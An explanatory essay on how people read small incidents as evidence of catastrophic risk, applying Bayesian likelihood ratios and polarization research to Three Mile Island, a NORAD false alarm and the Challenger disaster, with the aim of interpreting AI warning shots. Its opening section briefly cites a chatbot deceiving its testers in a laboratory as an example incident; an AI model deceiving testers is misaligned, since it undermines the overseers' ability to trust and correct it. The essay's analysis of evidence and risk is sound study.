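# How the public and experts read small AI incidents as evidence of risk, and how trust in experts shapes the debate

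## What a small incident can and cannot show

In arguments about dangerous technologies, a small incident is a failure, misbehaviour or test result that does little direct harm but is discussed as evidence about larger harm. Examples include a chatbot that deceives its testers in a laboratory and a pump failure at a power station that the operators bring under control. The larger concern is often catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or extinction. Nobody can estimate that chance by counting past catastrophes, because there have been few or none. People have to look for evidence in smaller events, and they disagree about what those events show.

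The classic case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. It had no detectable health effects, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, yet it brought sweeping changes to how American nuclear plants operate. In *Facts vs. Fears*, the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) noted that for some people the accident "proved" that a catastrophic meltdown could happen, while for others it confirmed that the plant's layers of safety systems worked.

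Three Mile Island was also a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Much of the disagreement over such events is about whether luck or safeguards prevented the harm. Many small incidents are not near misses, because they could never have caused serious harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, includes both realized harms and near harms, according to *RiskLens* (2026), a paper on using old incidents to assess new AI products.

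The debate involves a lay public, who have no professional knowledge of the technology, and an expert public, who do. Both groups include sceptics and worriers, so "experts against the public" is usually a poor description of the dispute. Expertise also doesn't guarantee good judgment about rare failures. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment would have to be before the clay beneath it gave way. Each engineer also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the right answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

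### Signal value

People react to a small incident mostly for its signal value, which is how much it seems to reveal about future danger, apart from the harm it did. The idea comes from Paul Slovic's research on risk perception. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), a paper Slovic co-wrote, explains that a train wreck may kill many people but cause little stir beyond the victims' families and friends, because everyone understands trains and knows that they sometimes crash. But a minor accident at a reactor or a genetic-engineering laboratory may alarm a whole country if people take it to mean that nobody properly understands or controls the hazard and that worse will follow.

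An event can signal risk even when no machine has failed. The same paper lists the resignation of regulators or company officials "in conscience" as a high-signal event, because the public may conclude that managers are concealing the risks. It also lists a scientific dispute over a health study, which suggests to the public that the experts do not understand the hazard.

Kasperson and colleagues proposed a framework, the social amplification of risk, to describe how people and institutions change news of an event as they pass it to the public. They call these intermediaries "stations": the scientist who assesses the risk, the agency that manages it, the news media, campaign groups, friends and colleagues. Each station selects some of the incoming information, interprets it, attaches values to it and sends on a changed version. The signal can grow or shrink on the way. Heavy coverage, open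 disputes among experts, dramatic presentation and loaded images (the mushroom cloud, for nuclear power) tend to enlarge it. By contrast, when the paper appeared, the well-documented dangers of smoking and indoor radon drew much less public concern than their death tolls would suggest. Reactions then have further effects that spread outward. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, French rivals were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, across all producers, then fell by more than a quarter.

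*It was titanic*, a critical essay from the James Hutton Institute, argues that it has never been clear whether the framework's stations amplify coverage out of proportion to the risk or amplify the risk itself. Kasperson and his co-authors had refused to separate "true" risk from "distorted" risk because they held that social reactions are part of what makes a risk large or small. That position is defensible for estimating how much an accident will eventually harm a society. But it doesn't help someone judge whether a reaction was justified, which requires an idea of how large the signal ought to have been.

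### What a single event can establish

An incident can show that a certain way of failing exists. This is useful because people are bad at noticing what a list of dangers leaves out. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, students looked at a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and estimated how often each was to blame. For some students, the experimenters had removed half the main causes from the diagram. If these students had fully accounted for the missing causes, the share assigned to "all other problems" would have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics, with about fifteen years of experience on average, did almost as badly.

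Official safety studies have the same weakness. The physicist John Holdren, quoted by Slovic and colleagues, argued in 1976 that nuclear plants are so complex that the chance of a serious error in the safety analysis is much larger than the tiny accident probability the analysis produces. If Holdren is right, a harmless failure that happens in a way no analyst had listed deserves attention because it is evidence about both the analysis and the machine.

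One incident cannot establish a rate. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that AI incident databases cannot measure risk, meaning likelihood and severity together, unless one also knows how widely people use the systems and what share of incidents is reported. They use self-driving cars as their worked example because the law requires companies to report incidents, and researchers can divide those incidents by distance travelled. For most AI systems, nobody has the figures needed to calculate such a rate.

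When people don't know how often something happens, they judge by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. This often works because common things are usually easy to recall, but it fails when the examples people see are unrepresentative. Two American newspapers in the 1970s ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost a hundred times as many people, and readers' estimates of the death tolls were skewed in the same direction. Slovic and colleagues note that the influence may run both ways, with editors printing what their readers already think important. A surge of stories about misbehaving AI could likewise reflect more misbehaviour, more use, more reporting or more interest, and readers can't tell which from the stories alone.

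### Bayes' rule and the worth of an incident

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, offers the yardstick that the amplification framework lacks. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, use it in its odds form. For a technology that is either dangerous or safe, that form is:

$$\frac{P(\text{danger}\mid\text{incident})}{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{incident})}=\frac{P(\text{incident}\mid\text{danger})}{P(\text{incident}\mid\text{safe})}\times\frac{P(\text{danger})}{P(\text{safe})}$$

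The last fraction is the prior odds, meaning the odds the reader gave to the technology being dangerous before hearing of the incident. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the incident is if the technology is dangerous than if it is not. A ratio above 1 should make the reader more worried, and a ratio below 1 less worried. If the ratio is 1, the reader's level of worry should not change, however frightening the incident was. Signal value can be thought of as the likelihood ratio an audience perceives, which may be far from the ratio it could justify.

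Suppose an AI system does something that is twice as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 2. A reader who puts the chance of danger at 1% holds odds of 1 to 99. Doubling them gives 2 to 99, or about 2%. Another reader starts at 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7, and ends at 6 to 7, or about 46%. Both readers give the incident the same weight as evidence, but the first has moved by one percentage point and the second by sixteen. If they argue about it in public, the first will look complacent and the second alarmist. If the ratio is only 1.1, the second reader moves only to about 32%.

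Ratios close to 1 are easy to mistake for large ones. Suppose a dangerous AI system has a 99% chance of producing some embarrassing failure within a year, and a safe one has a 90% chance, because complicated software fails all the time. A failure would match the worried reader's prediction, but the ratio would be only 99 to 90, or 1.1. People make this mistake when they consider how well the event fits the theory that the system is dangerous, but not how well it fits the theory that it is safe. A year with no failure would be far more informative. It would be ten times as likely if the system were safe, and it would lower the reader's estimate of the probability of danger from 30% to about 4%.

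Weak evidence adds up if the pieces are independent. Ten independent incidents, each with a ratio of 1.1, have a combined ratio of about 2.6, which would raise the same reader's estimate from 30% to 53%. Ten news stories about one incident are not independent, and neither are ten failures of one model from one cause, so their ratios can't be multiplied this way. A single event with a very high ratio could raise the estimate as much at once. That is part of what people hope for from a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that persuades people of a larger danger and moves them to act.

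### Where two readers part ways

The most obvious way readers differ is in their priors, but this cannot explain every disagreement. Two people who assign an incident the same likelihood ratio must update in the same direction, even if their priors differ. Yet after Three Mile Island, some people grew more afraid and others more confident.

Jern and colleagues show how people can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence without reasoning badly, because they hold different background beliefs. In their simplest example, Alice and Bob look at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Jones is playing white, so he concludes that Jones is.

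In a near miss, the background question is usually what stopped the harm. A report that a plant had a breakdown and contained it provides two pieces of evidence. Each has a ratio comparing how likely it is at a dangerous plant with how likely it is at a safe one, and the two ratios multiply. Suppose two readers both start with a 30% estimate that the plant is dangerous. The first thinks breakdowns happen nearly everywhere (a ratio of 1.1) but that containment is only half as likely at a dangerous plant as at a safe one (0.5). The combined ratio is 0.55, which lowers this reader's estimate to about 19%. The second thinks a breakdown is twice as likely at a dangerous plant (2) and that containment was mostly luck (0.9). The combined ratio is 1.8, which raises the estimate to about 44%. Jern and colleagues offer a similar explanation for Scott Plous's experiments on contained nuclear breakdowns,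 with "fault-tolerant" and "fault-free" worldviews in place of these invented numbers.

This shows that opposite readings can be rational, but not that they usually are. Jern and colleagues say they do not know what people in the older experiments were assuming. In their simulations with randomly chosen probabilities, the beliefs of two ideal reasoners moved further apart in only about 5% to 12% of trials, even when the setup included a suitable background question. Anyone who attributes opposite readings to different assumptions should therefore state those assumptions, so that others can check whether safeguards or luck kept the incident small.

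The remaining difference is over whether to believe the report, which depends on trust in its source. Readers seldom witness an incident. They have a statement from a company, a journalist or a researcher, so they need to compare how probable that statement is if AI is dangerous with how probable it is if AI is safe. Suppose the incident itself has a probability of 40% if AI is dangerous and 20% if it is safe. A reader who starts with a 30% estimate that AI is dangerous and trusts the source completely goes to 46%, as before. If the reader instead thinks there is an even chance that the same story would have appeared had nothing happened, the story has a probability of 70% if AI is dangerous and 60% if it is safe. The ratio drops from 2 to about 1.17, and the reader's estimate rises only to 33%.

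The same applies to reassurance. An industry-affiliated expert is someone whom the companies being judged employ, fund or give access. If a reader believes that such an expert would call the safeguards adequate whether or not they were, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the reader is right to ignore it given that belief, though the belief may be unfair. Kasperson and colleagues likewise expected a press release from the nuclear industry to be much less credible than a message from an independent scientist. An admission of failure normally counts for more, because a company has reasons to keep quiet, though a company that profits from a reputation for powerful products may have fewer such reasons. If institutions also lose trust more easily than they gain it (a trust asymmetry), one bad episode could make people discount many later reports, including accurate ones.

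### What would count as bias

Biased assimilation means reading evidence as support for what one already believes. The term comes from a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They chose 48 Stanford students, half for the death penalty and half against, and gave them all two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one that they do not. Each side rated the study it agreed with as better conducted and more convincing, and reported holding its original view more strongly after reading both.

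The experiment's last finding is weaker than its fame suggests. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock repeated the experiment in the appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), and 118 people who read the same mixture of studies gave almost exactly the same lopsided ratings. But everyone in the original experiment had seen both studies, so there was no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people different amounts of evidence for and against, supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence they had read, which suggests that people can rate a study as poor and still learn from it. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao had reached a compatible result in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), where mixed evidence did polarize people, but infrequently.

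Neither a low opinion of an unwelcome report nor an unusual prior is enough to show that someone is biased. The philosopher Thomas Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* describes a case that clearly does show bias. A dogmatist reasons that because a belief is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, and so dismisses that evidence without examining it. The dogmatist's final belief then depends on which evidence came first, though the order should make no difference. A reader who hears of an AI failure on Monday and a convincing explanation of it on Tuesday should reach the same conclusion as someone who heard them in the opposite order.

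Kelly adds that most people in the experiments were not dogmatists of this kind. They paid more attention to evidence against their views than to evidence for them, and looked harder for flaws in it. This habit is more difficult to judge, because the flaws a hostile reader finds can be real. An AI company's critics may well be the first to notice that a reassuring test was too easy. The problem is that people leave the evidence they like unexamined. Someone who demands the full transcript of every alarming test but accepts every comforting one from its summary will drift towards believing that AI is safe, even if each of their criticisms is sound.

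Another test is whether people can predict how incidents will change their opinions. On the standard Bayesian view, as Kevin Dorst explains in *Rational Polarization* (2023), a person's current opinion must match their best estimate of their future rational opinion. Anyone who already knows that next month's AI incidents will leave them more worried, whatever those incidents turn out to be, should be more worried today. Likewise, someone who expects to be reassured every time should already be less worried. Dorst rejects the standard assumptions and argues that people can polarize predictably and still be rational, so failing this test does not prove bias. But it is a good reason to ask what kind of incident would have shifted the person's opinion in the other direction.

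## Nuclear breakdowns: opposite lessons from the same report

To study the disagreement over Three Mile Island, the psychologist Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of a nuclear technology the same short account of a breakdown that had done no harm. Their opinions moved apart. In *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*, Plous (1991) took this as a sign of bias, because he thought people interpret a breakdown in whatever way protects the view they already hold. Other researchers have since argued that unbiased readers could have produced the same results.

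### What Plous found

In one experiment, Plous divided participants by whether they thought nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation, made the United States safer or less safe. Everyone then read the same article about a real false alarm that had put American forces on heightened alert for war with the Soviet Union for three minutes, until officials realized the error. *Apparent Bias*, by the economists Benoît and Dubra (2019), reports that each group held its original view more strongly after reading the article.

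On 3 and 6 June 1980, computers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, produced false alerts. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, an airborne command post taxied into position for an emergency take-off but stayed on the ground because the missile warning systems showed nothing unusual. The event supports two readings, because a computer wrongly started preparations for nuclear war and a routine check stopped them.

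Plous found the same split over nuclear power. Supporters and opponents read identical descriptions of a real breakdown that the plant had safely contained. Jern and colleagues report that supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe and opponents more certain that it was unsafe.

In their comments, pronuclear participants focused mostly on the safeguards, and antinuclear participants on the breakdown. Plous also asked participants whether the reliability of the main equipment or of the safeguards mattered more for judging safety. Those who chose the safeguards tended to become more confident in deterrence after reading, while those who chose the main equipment tended to become less confident.

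Most participants had already heard of the false alarm, so they may have been repeating a rehearsed argument. But Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, note that Plous also ran a version with near misses that his participants did not know about, and the two sides still moved apart. The people who reported being most involved in the issue moved furthest.

### The death penalty experiment

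The model for this work was the death penalty experiment in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), in which people read two invented studies and answered questions on scales from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the study that agreed with them at 1.5 and the other at −1.6. Opponents rated both below zero, but gave −0.3 to the one that agreed with them and −2.1 to the other. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

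Each participant first saw a card with only a study's result, and both groups moved in the direction of the evidence. A finding that executions deter murder raised belief in deterrence by 1.9 points among supporters and 0.7 among opponents. The opposite finding lowered it by 0.9 and 1.6, respectively. Participants then read the details of each study, along with criticisms of its methods and the researchers' replies. After that, supporters reported that the study contradicting their view had raised their belief in deterrence by 0.7 points, and opponents reported that the study contradicting theirs had lowered it by 1.0. The argument over the evidence seems to have divided the groups more than the bare result did.

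Plous's participants read a single breakdown report rather than two conflicting studies, so they couldn't reject one study as badly done. Unless they thought the report was false, they could disagree only about which half of it mattered.

### Does the result hold up?

Lord and his co-authors asked people how much their opinions had changed, rather than comparing their opinions before and after. This is a weak measure, because someone who strongly favours the death penalty may answer "more in favour" just to show which side they are on.

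Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies to see how general the effect was. They found polarization in the changes people reported in their views on capital punishment, and it was generally stronger among those with extreme views. But according to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, no replication of the death penalty experiment that measured opinions at the start and again at the end has found polarization. Polarization could still be real but infrequent, as *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* found, because a few people can become more extreme without moving the group averages further apart. The doubt about self-reports applies equally to any breakdown experiment that asks readers how their views have changed.

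Later work on energy suggests that the effect depends on the topic. *Biased processing and opinion polarization* (2022) measured how people's attitudes to six ways of generating electricity changed after they read arguments, with between 170 and 197 people for each technology. The researchers fitted a model in which a number, β, represents how strongly people favour arguments that suit their existing attitude. In the model, people who see the same arguments move closer together in their attitudes if β is below ½ and further apart if it is above. The best-fitting value of β was clearly below ½ for gas and biomass, and slightly above ½ for the other four technologies, which included coal and solar power. The researchers speculate that the results differ because public argument over gas and biomass is recent, while the argument over coal, wind and solar power is old. If they are right, people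 may need to be familiar with a dispute before new evidence divides them.

Another experiment, *Public Response to a Near-Miss Nuclear Accident Scenario*, varied what stopped the accident, which Plous had left for his readers to decide. It presented 773 people with a simulated loss of reactor coolant caused by a software failure, a cyberattack or an earthquake. Depending on the version, a fail-safe design, an individual expert or a chance coincidence halted the accident. The experiment tests how the explanation of a near miss affects people's response to it, whereas Plous gave both sides the same account and found that they disagreed.

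### How unbiased readers can split

Even if Plous's result is sound, it shows bias only if unbiased readers would have behaved differently, and Jern and colleagues argue that they might not have. For example, two readers might both think there is a 10% chance that a plant is unsafe, then learn that it has had a fault and that the safeguards contained it.

One reader, who will end up a supporter, believes every plant has faults, so the fault doesn't change their estimate of the danger. They are less sure about containment, which they expect to hold with a probability of 0.99 if the plant is safe and 0.5 if it is not. Since containment held, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.99, or about 0.51. The odds of danger fall from 1:9 to about 1:18, a probability of about 5%.

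The other reader, a future opponent, assumes containment works but is unsure how often faults occur. This reader expects a fault with a probability of 0.05 if the plant is safe and 0.2 if it is not. A fault is therefore four times as likely at an unsafe plant, so the odds that this plant is unsafe rise to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

Both readers followed Bayes' rule exactly. They agree about the report and started with the same opinion of the plant, but they disagree about how nuclear plants work. Engineers could investigate this by checking whether badly run plants have more faults than well-run ones and whether their safeguards fail more often. If both doubts are justified, the two ratios multiply to about 2, and each reader should have raised their estimate to about 18%.

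This example explains how two readers can split, but not why whole groups did, as Plous found. Benoît and Dubra point out that if people's views about safeguards were unrelated to their views about nuclear weapons, the false alarm would have reassured some supporters and some opponents and worried others, so the shifts within each group would have cancelled out. Something must explain why the people who trusted the technology were also the ones who thought safeguards mattered most.

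They answer that earlier incidents had already divided people into camps. Suppose the plant in the example has another contained fault, independent of the last one, and the two readers apply the same reasoning.

| Reader | Likelihood ratio of each report | Chance of danger at the start | After one report | After two reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes faults for granted | 0.51 | 10% | 5% | 3% |
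| Takes containment for granted | 4 | 10% | 31% | 64% |

These readers' opinions came from how they interpreted contained faults. But an experimenter who met them after the first report would label one a supporter and the other an opponent, then see each become more extreme after reading the second. This would look just like people defending their prejudices.

Benoît and Dubra call evidence "equivocal" when its meaning flips with the answer to some background question. In the example, let *c* be the report of a contained fault. Let *H* mean that faults strike safe and unsafe plants alike, and *L* that containment works equally well at both. The report is equivocal because

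$$P(c\mid \text{safe},H)>P(c\mid \text{unsafe},H)\quad\text{and}\quad P(c\mid \text{safe},L)<P(c\mid \text{unsafe},L)$$

They prove that, in their model, shared evidence can push the views of two unbiased people apart only if it is equivocal or "unbalanced". Unbalanced evidence favours the same answer to the background question regardless of whether the plant is safe. For instance, a report might convince everyone that faults are common but alarm only those who already associate common faults with unsafe plants.

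### When experts disagree with you

Jern and colleagues offer a different explanation for the death penalty experiment, based on trust in experts. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that executions deter murder, but thinks there is an 80% chance that most experts believe the opposite. Bob is 80% sure that executions do not deter murder, and he too thinks most experts probably disagree with him. Both assume that a study gives the correct answer nine times in ten when the expert consensus is right, but only half the time when it is wrong, because the researchers' own bias then works against the truth.

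Now they read one study on each side. Most studies should agree if the experts are right, so conflicting results are much more likely if the experts are wrong. Alice therefore becomes more confident that the experts are wrong, which to her means that executions deter. Her belief in deterrence rises from 80% to about 88%. Bob reasons the same way, and his falls from 20% to about 12%.

Nobody knows whether the Stanford students thought this way, but the example shows how distrust of experts can lead people to see the same mixed findings as support for opposite conclusions, even if their reasoning after the initial distrust is sound.

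This distrust was part of the nuclear debate. Levi and Holder (1988), in *Psychological Factors in the Nuclear Power Controversy*, surveyed 289 undergraduates at a college near a nuclear plant. Supporters and opponents knew equally many facts about nuclear power, but supporters trusted information from government and industry officials more and were more confident that officials would protect the public. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it can't show whether trust led to support or the reverse.

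### What Plous's design cannot separate

Plous's results raise the same problem of cause and effect. He found that people who opposed nuclear energy were much more likely to think that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster was relevant to the United States. In his interpretation, opponents decided that Chernobyl was relevant because they wanted to keep opposing nuclear energy. Benoît and Dubra propose the reverse, that people who thought Chernobyl was relevant had concluded that nuclear energy was dangerous, and so were already opponents when Plous studied them. Either explanation would produce the same correlation, and the same link between people's opinions and their answers about safeguards.

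To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to measure people's beliefs about faults and safeguards before they had a particular technology to defend, or change those beliefs at random and see whether their opinions changed too. *Rational Irrationality* partly does this kind of work for climate change, by fitting Bayesian models to experimental data to identify what contributes to polarization.

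Most of Benoît and Dubra's predictions do not help decide the matter. Their model implies that people with strong opinions should polarize more, and so should experts who know the same body of evidence and still disagree. Plous's finding about highly involved participants fits this, but it also fits the theory that people who care more about an issue are more biased about it.

A more useful prediction is that people who were divided by one kind of evidence should not split along the same lines over a new kind. A simple theory of bias does not predict this, because a partisan can twist new evidence as easily as old. Benoît and Dubra cite Miller and colleagues, who found no general polarization over affirmative action when the arguments seemed unfamiliar to participants. This is modest support, since Benoît and Dubra admit that they designed their model partly to yield this prediction. Plous's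 version with unknown near misses does not count against the model, because participants already knew this kind of evidence even though the incidents were new to them.

A harder problem for the rational explanation is that everyone in the deterrence experiment already knew there had been no accidental nuclear war. A supporter who took faults for granted would already have inferred that the safeguards had caught them. Learning about one more caught fault should have changed very little, unless it suggested that faults were more common than the supporter had thought, or the details of the safeguards were impressive. The opponents' reaction is easier to justify, because the malfunction could have been news to them.

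To be consistent, anyone reassured by contained accidents must also be alarmed by an uncontained one. The supporter in the worked example expected containment to work 99% of the time at a safe plant and half the time at an unsafe one. If a fault is not contained, this reader's estimate of danger should rise from 10% to about 85%. The assumptions that justify a little reassurance after each success also require this large increase after a failure, so a supporter who explains the failure away has abandoned the reasoning behind the reassurance. The opponent should adjust too, though much less, lowering their estimate from 10% to about 9% after a period without any fault.

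Kevin Dorst's *Rational Polarization* argues that the accounts of Jern and colleagues and of Benoît and Dubra cannot justify *predictable* polarization, in which people can predict how their own opinions will change. A single experiment can't show whether Plous's participants could do this. Researchers would need to follow the same people through several incidents, good and bad, and see whether any of them ever moved the other way.

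### Opinion after real accidents

Chernobyl gave supporters of nuclear power an obvious reason to lose confidence. The reactor "breached containment", as *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk* (1988) puts it, and released several percent of its radioactive material, the largest release from any technological disaster then on record. *The Scientific Consensus on Nuclear Power Plant Safety One Year After Chernobyl* (Bisconti, 2021) describes two surveys of American scientists and engineers conducted a year after the accident. In a random sample of 500 from a directory of scientists, 72% gave nuclear plants a high safety rating, and 82% thought American plants had a safer design than Chernobyl's. If they were right about the design, their confidence was reasonable, because a failure of one kind of reactor is weaker evidence about another. But without the same scientists' ratings from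 before the accident, the surveys can't establish whether Chernobyl changed their minds.

Three Mile Island is a better comparison, because pollsters had been asking about nuclear power for years. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports that in Harris polls, supporters of building more plants outnumbered opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by 1 point shortly after it. If the change came entirely from people switching from support to opposition, about one American in eight switched.

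Plous's experiments alone would not lead anyone to expect such a strong shift in one direction. If supporters had become more supportive and opponents more opposed, the totals would have stayed about the same. Polls like these count the people on each side but don't measure how sure they are, so some committed supporters may well have grown more confident while others changed sides. Ten years later, the British journalist Henry Fairlie still insisted that "the fail-safe system worked", in a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1994), though he acknowledged that most Americans remembered the accident as a catastrophe.

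The results may differ because Plous compared people on opposing sides, while a national poll also includes people with weak opinions. Miller and colleagues' finding that extreme views go with stronger polarization fits this explanation. A partial meltdown with enormous press coverage may also have been stronger evidence than a short article about a brief malfunction. Many people also knew little about the accident. In one poll a week after it, 21% of respondents in the Rocky Mountain states called themselves basically uninformed about it, and only 23% said they were well informed.

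Later polls show that support for a technology can fall even when most people think it has become safer. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* reported that 60% of Americans in a 1999 Associated Press poll said nuclear plants had become safer. Yet half thought a serious accident was likely at an American plant, the same share as in a 1989 poll, and support for nuclear electricity had fallen 10 points to 45%. Both polls came after Chernobyl, so they don't measure its immediate effect.

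The committed supporters and opponents whom Plous studied may now be a small part of the public. The polling firm Bisconti Research (2026) finds that most Americans only "somewhat" favour or "somewhat" oppose nuclear energy, and that among those with strong opinions, supporters outnumber opponents by six to one.

### From reactors to AI

*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* uses the accident as a model for how the public might respond to an AI failure. It describes relatively minor damage leading people to successfully demand new safety laws. The Harris figures support part of this account, since opinion moved towards concern. But a historical analogy cannot show how people who already disagree about AI would interpret the same incident.

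Researchers could test this with Plous's method. They would pick a real case in which an AI system misbehaved and its developers stopped it in time. Before showing participants anything to read, they would ask how often well-designed AI systems misbehave and how reliably developers catch it. Some participants would then read about the incident and others about something unrelated, and everyone would state their opinion of AI risk before and after reading.

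Benoît and Dubra's theory predicts that, in such an experiment, people whose opinions of AI rest on other things, such as its effect on jobs or its usefulness at work, will not split by their existing attitudes when they first read about a contained failure. The split should appear later, once they have read enough of these stories for their reactions to have shaped which side they are on. If they split by prior attitude at the first story, that would support Plous's explanation.

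## NASA's close calls: how experts read their own near misses

Plous's supporters and opponents did not run the systems they judged. NASA's engineers and managers worked on the space shuttle themselves, and they also disagreed about what to conclude from faults that had not yet caused harm. Twice, those who considered a recurring fault tolerable prevailed, and each time a crew of seven died.

The first loss was the shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters that helped lift the shuttle off the ground. Each joint relied on a pair of rubber O-rings to keep the gas in.

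### The "safety factor of three"

Some engineers had worried about the joints for years. In 1977, four years before the first shuttle flew, two engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center urged a redesign, but NASA rejected their judgment. On some later flights, gas ate away part of a ring (erosion) or leaked past it (blow-by). All 24 missions before Challenger's last one still returned safely. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the disaster, titled one chapter of its report "An Accident Rooted in History".

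*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to that report, describes how officials treated the damage as a reason for confidence. On an earlier flight, 51-C, erosion had reached a third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Officials concluded that the rings had "a safety factor of three".

Feynman replied with the example of a bridge. Engineers may build a bridge to hold three times its expected load, in case it is overloaded or its materials are flawed. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The bridge was not designed to crack, just as the O-rings were not designed to erode. The erosion showed that the engineers did not understand the joint, so they could not know how deep the erosion would go next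 time.

NASA's mathematical model of the erosion was a curve fitted to scattered data, without a full physical explanation. Some measurements were twice the curve's prediction and some were half, so Feynman concluded that erosion twice as deep as predicted would be unsurprising for this reason alone. Erosion that deep would use up most of the supposed margin of three, even without the model's other uncertainties, such as the strength of the gas jet, which depended on holes in the joint's putty. Blow-by also showed that a ring might fail without eroding all the way through.

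Officials also pointed to earlier flights that had survived the same risk. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next". The comparison is slightly unfair, because a player knows the odds, while NASA was trying to work them out. Each safe flight was therefore some evidence of safety, though how much is an open question.

### One in a hundred, or one in a hundred thousand

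Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. If management were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The 24 safe flights were only weak evidence for the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 over the engineers' 1 in 100. NASA had a 79% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss if the engineers were right, and was almost certain to do so if the managers were. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.79, and someone who began by giving the two estimates equal odds should still have given the engineers' a 44% probability. The ring erosion was evidence for the engineers' estimate. If damaged rings were even twice as likely on a 1-in-100 shuttle as on a 1-in-100,000 one, the combined ratio for the whole record would be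 about 1.6, in the engineers' favour.

Other rockets provided better evidence. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs. He thought great care might bring it below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

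The shuttle's main engines, a separate system that worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, produced a similar spread of opinion.

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

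The Marshall engineers reported to managers whose risk estimate was more than 300 times lower than theirs. The independent consultant was the most pessimistic, as we would expect if having a stake in the programme made people optimistic, though a single consultant proves little. An outsider who decided to trust NASA would not have known which estimate to believe.

The shuttle's later record fits the engineers' estimate of the risk better than the managers'. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before it retired the fleet in 2011, and two of them, or about 1 in 68, ended in the loss of the shuttle and crew. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of two or more losses in 135 missions is about 39%. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it is about one in a million.

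According to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, the version of the commission's report that President Reagan received in June 1986 did not yet include Feynman's criticism.

### How a warning becomes routine

Feynman accused management of exaggerating the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", and left open whether it was trying to convince others or itself. The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered an explanation, which she called the normalization of deviance, that doesn't require anyone to exaggerate. As *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) summarizes the idea, once an organization has absorbed a warning sign into its routine, further signs of the same kind no longer stand out. People come to see them as part of how a safe system normally behaves.

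Feynman's account of the engines' turbine blades shows how a safety standard can weaken. The original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the running time NASA wanted to certify. The US aviation regulator, which used the same rule, treated a cracked blade as a failure. When cracks appeared in the shuttle's blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA dropped the doubling and set the limit at 1,375 seconds. Inspectors had last found that blade free of cracks at 1,100 seconds, so it could have cracked well before the limit. Finally, NASA counted only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

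Rae and Alexander, drawing on Vaughan, say that before Challenger NASA put a great deal of effort into finding and managing safety issues but was very reluctant to believe that any of them was a real problem. They use the term "probative blindness" for a safety activity that gives people more confidence than its findings justify. If a review would approve the launch whether or not the joint was dangerous, its approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of safety, however many engineers take part. An expert's sincerity is also limited evidence that the expert is correct. If Vaughan is right, NASA officials could have known the shuttle well, sincerely believed their own reassurances and still been badly wrong.

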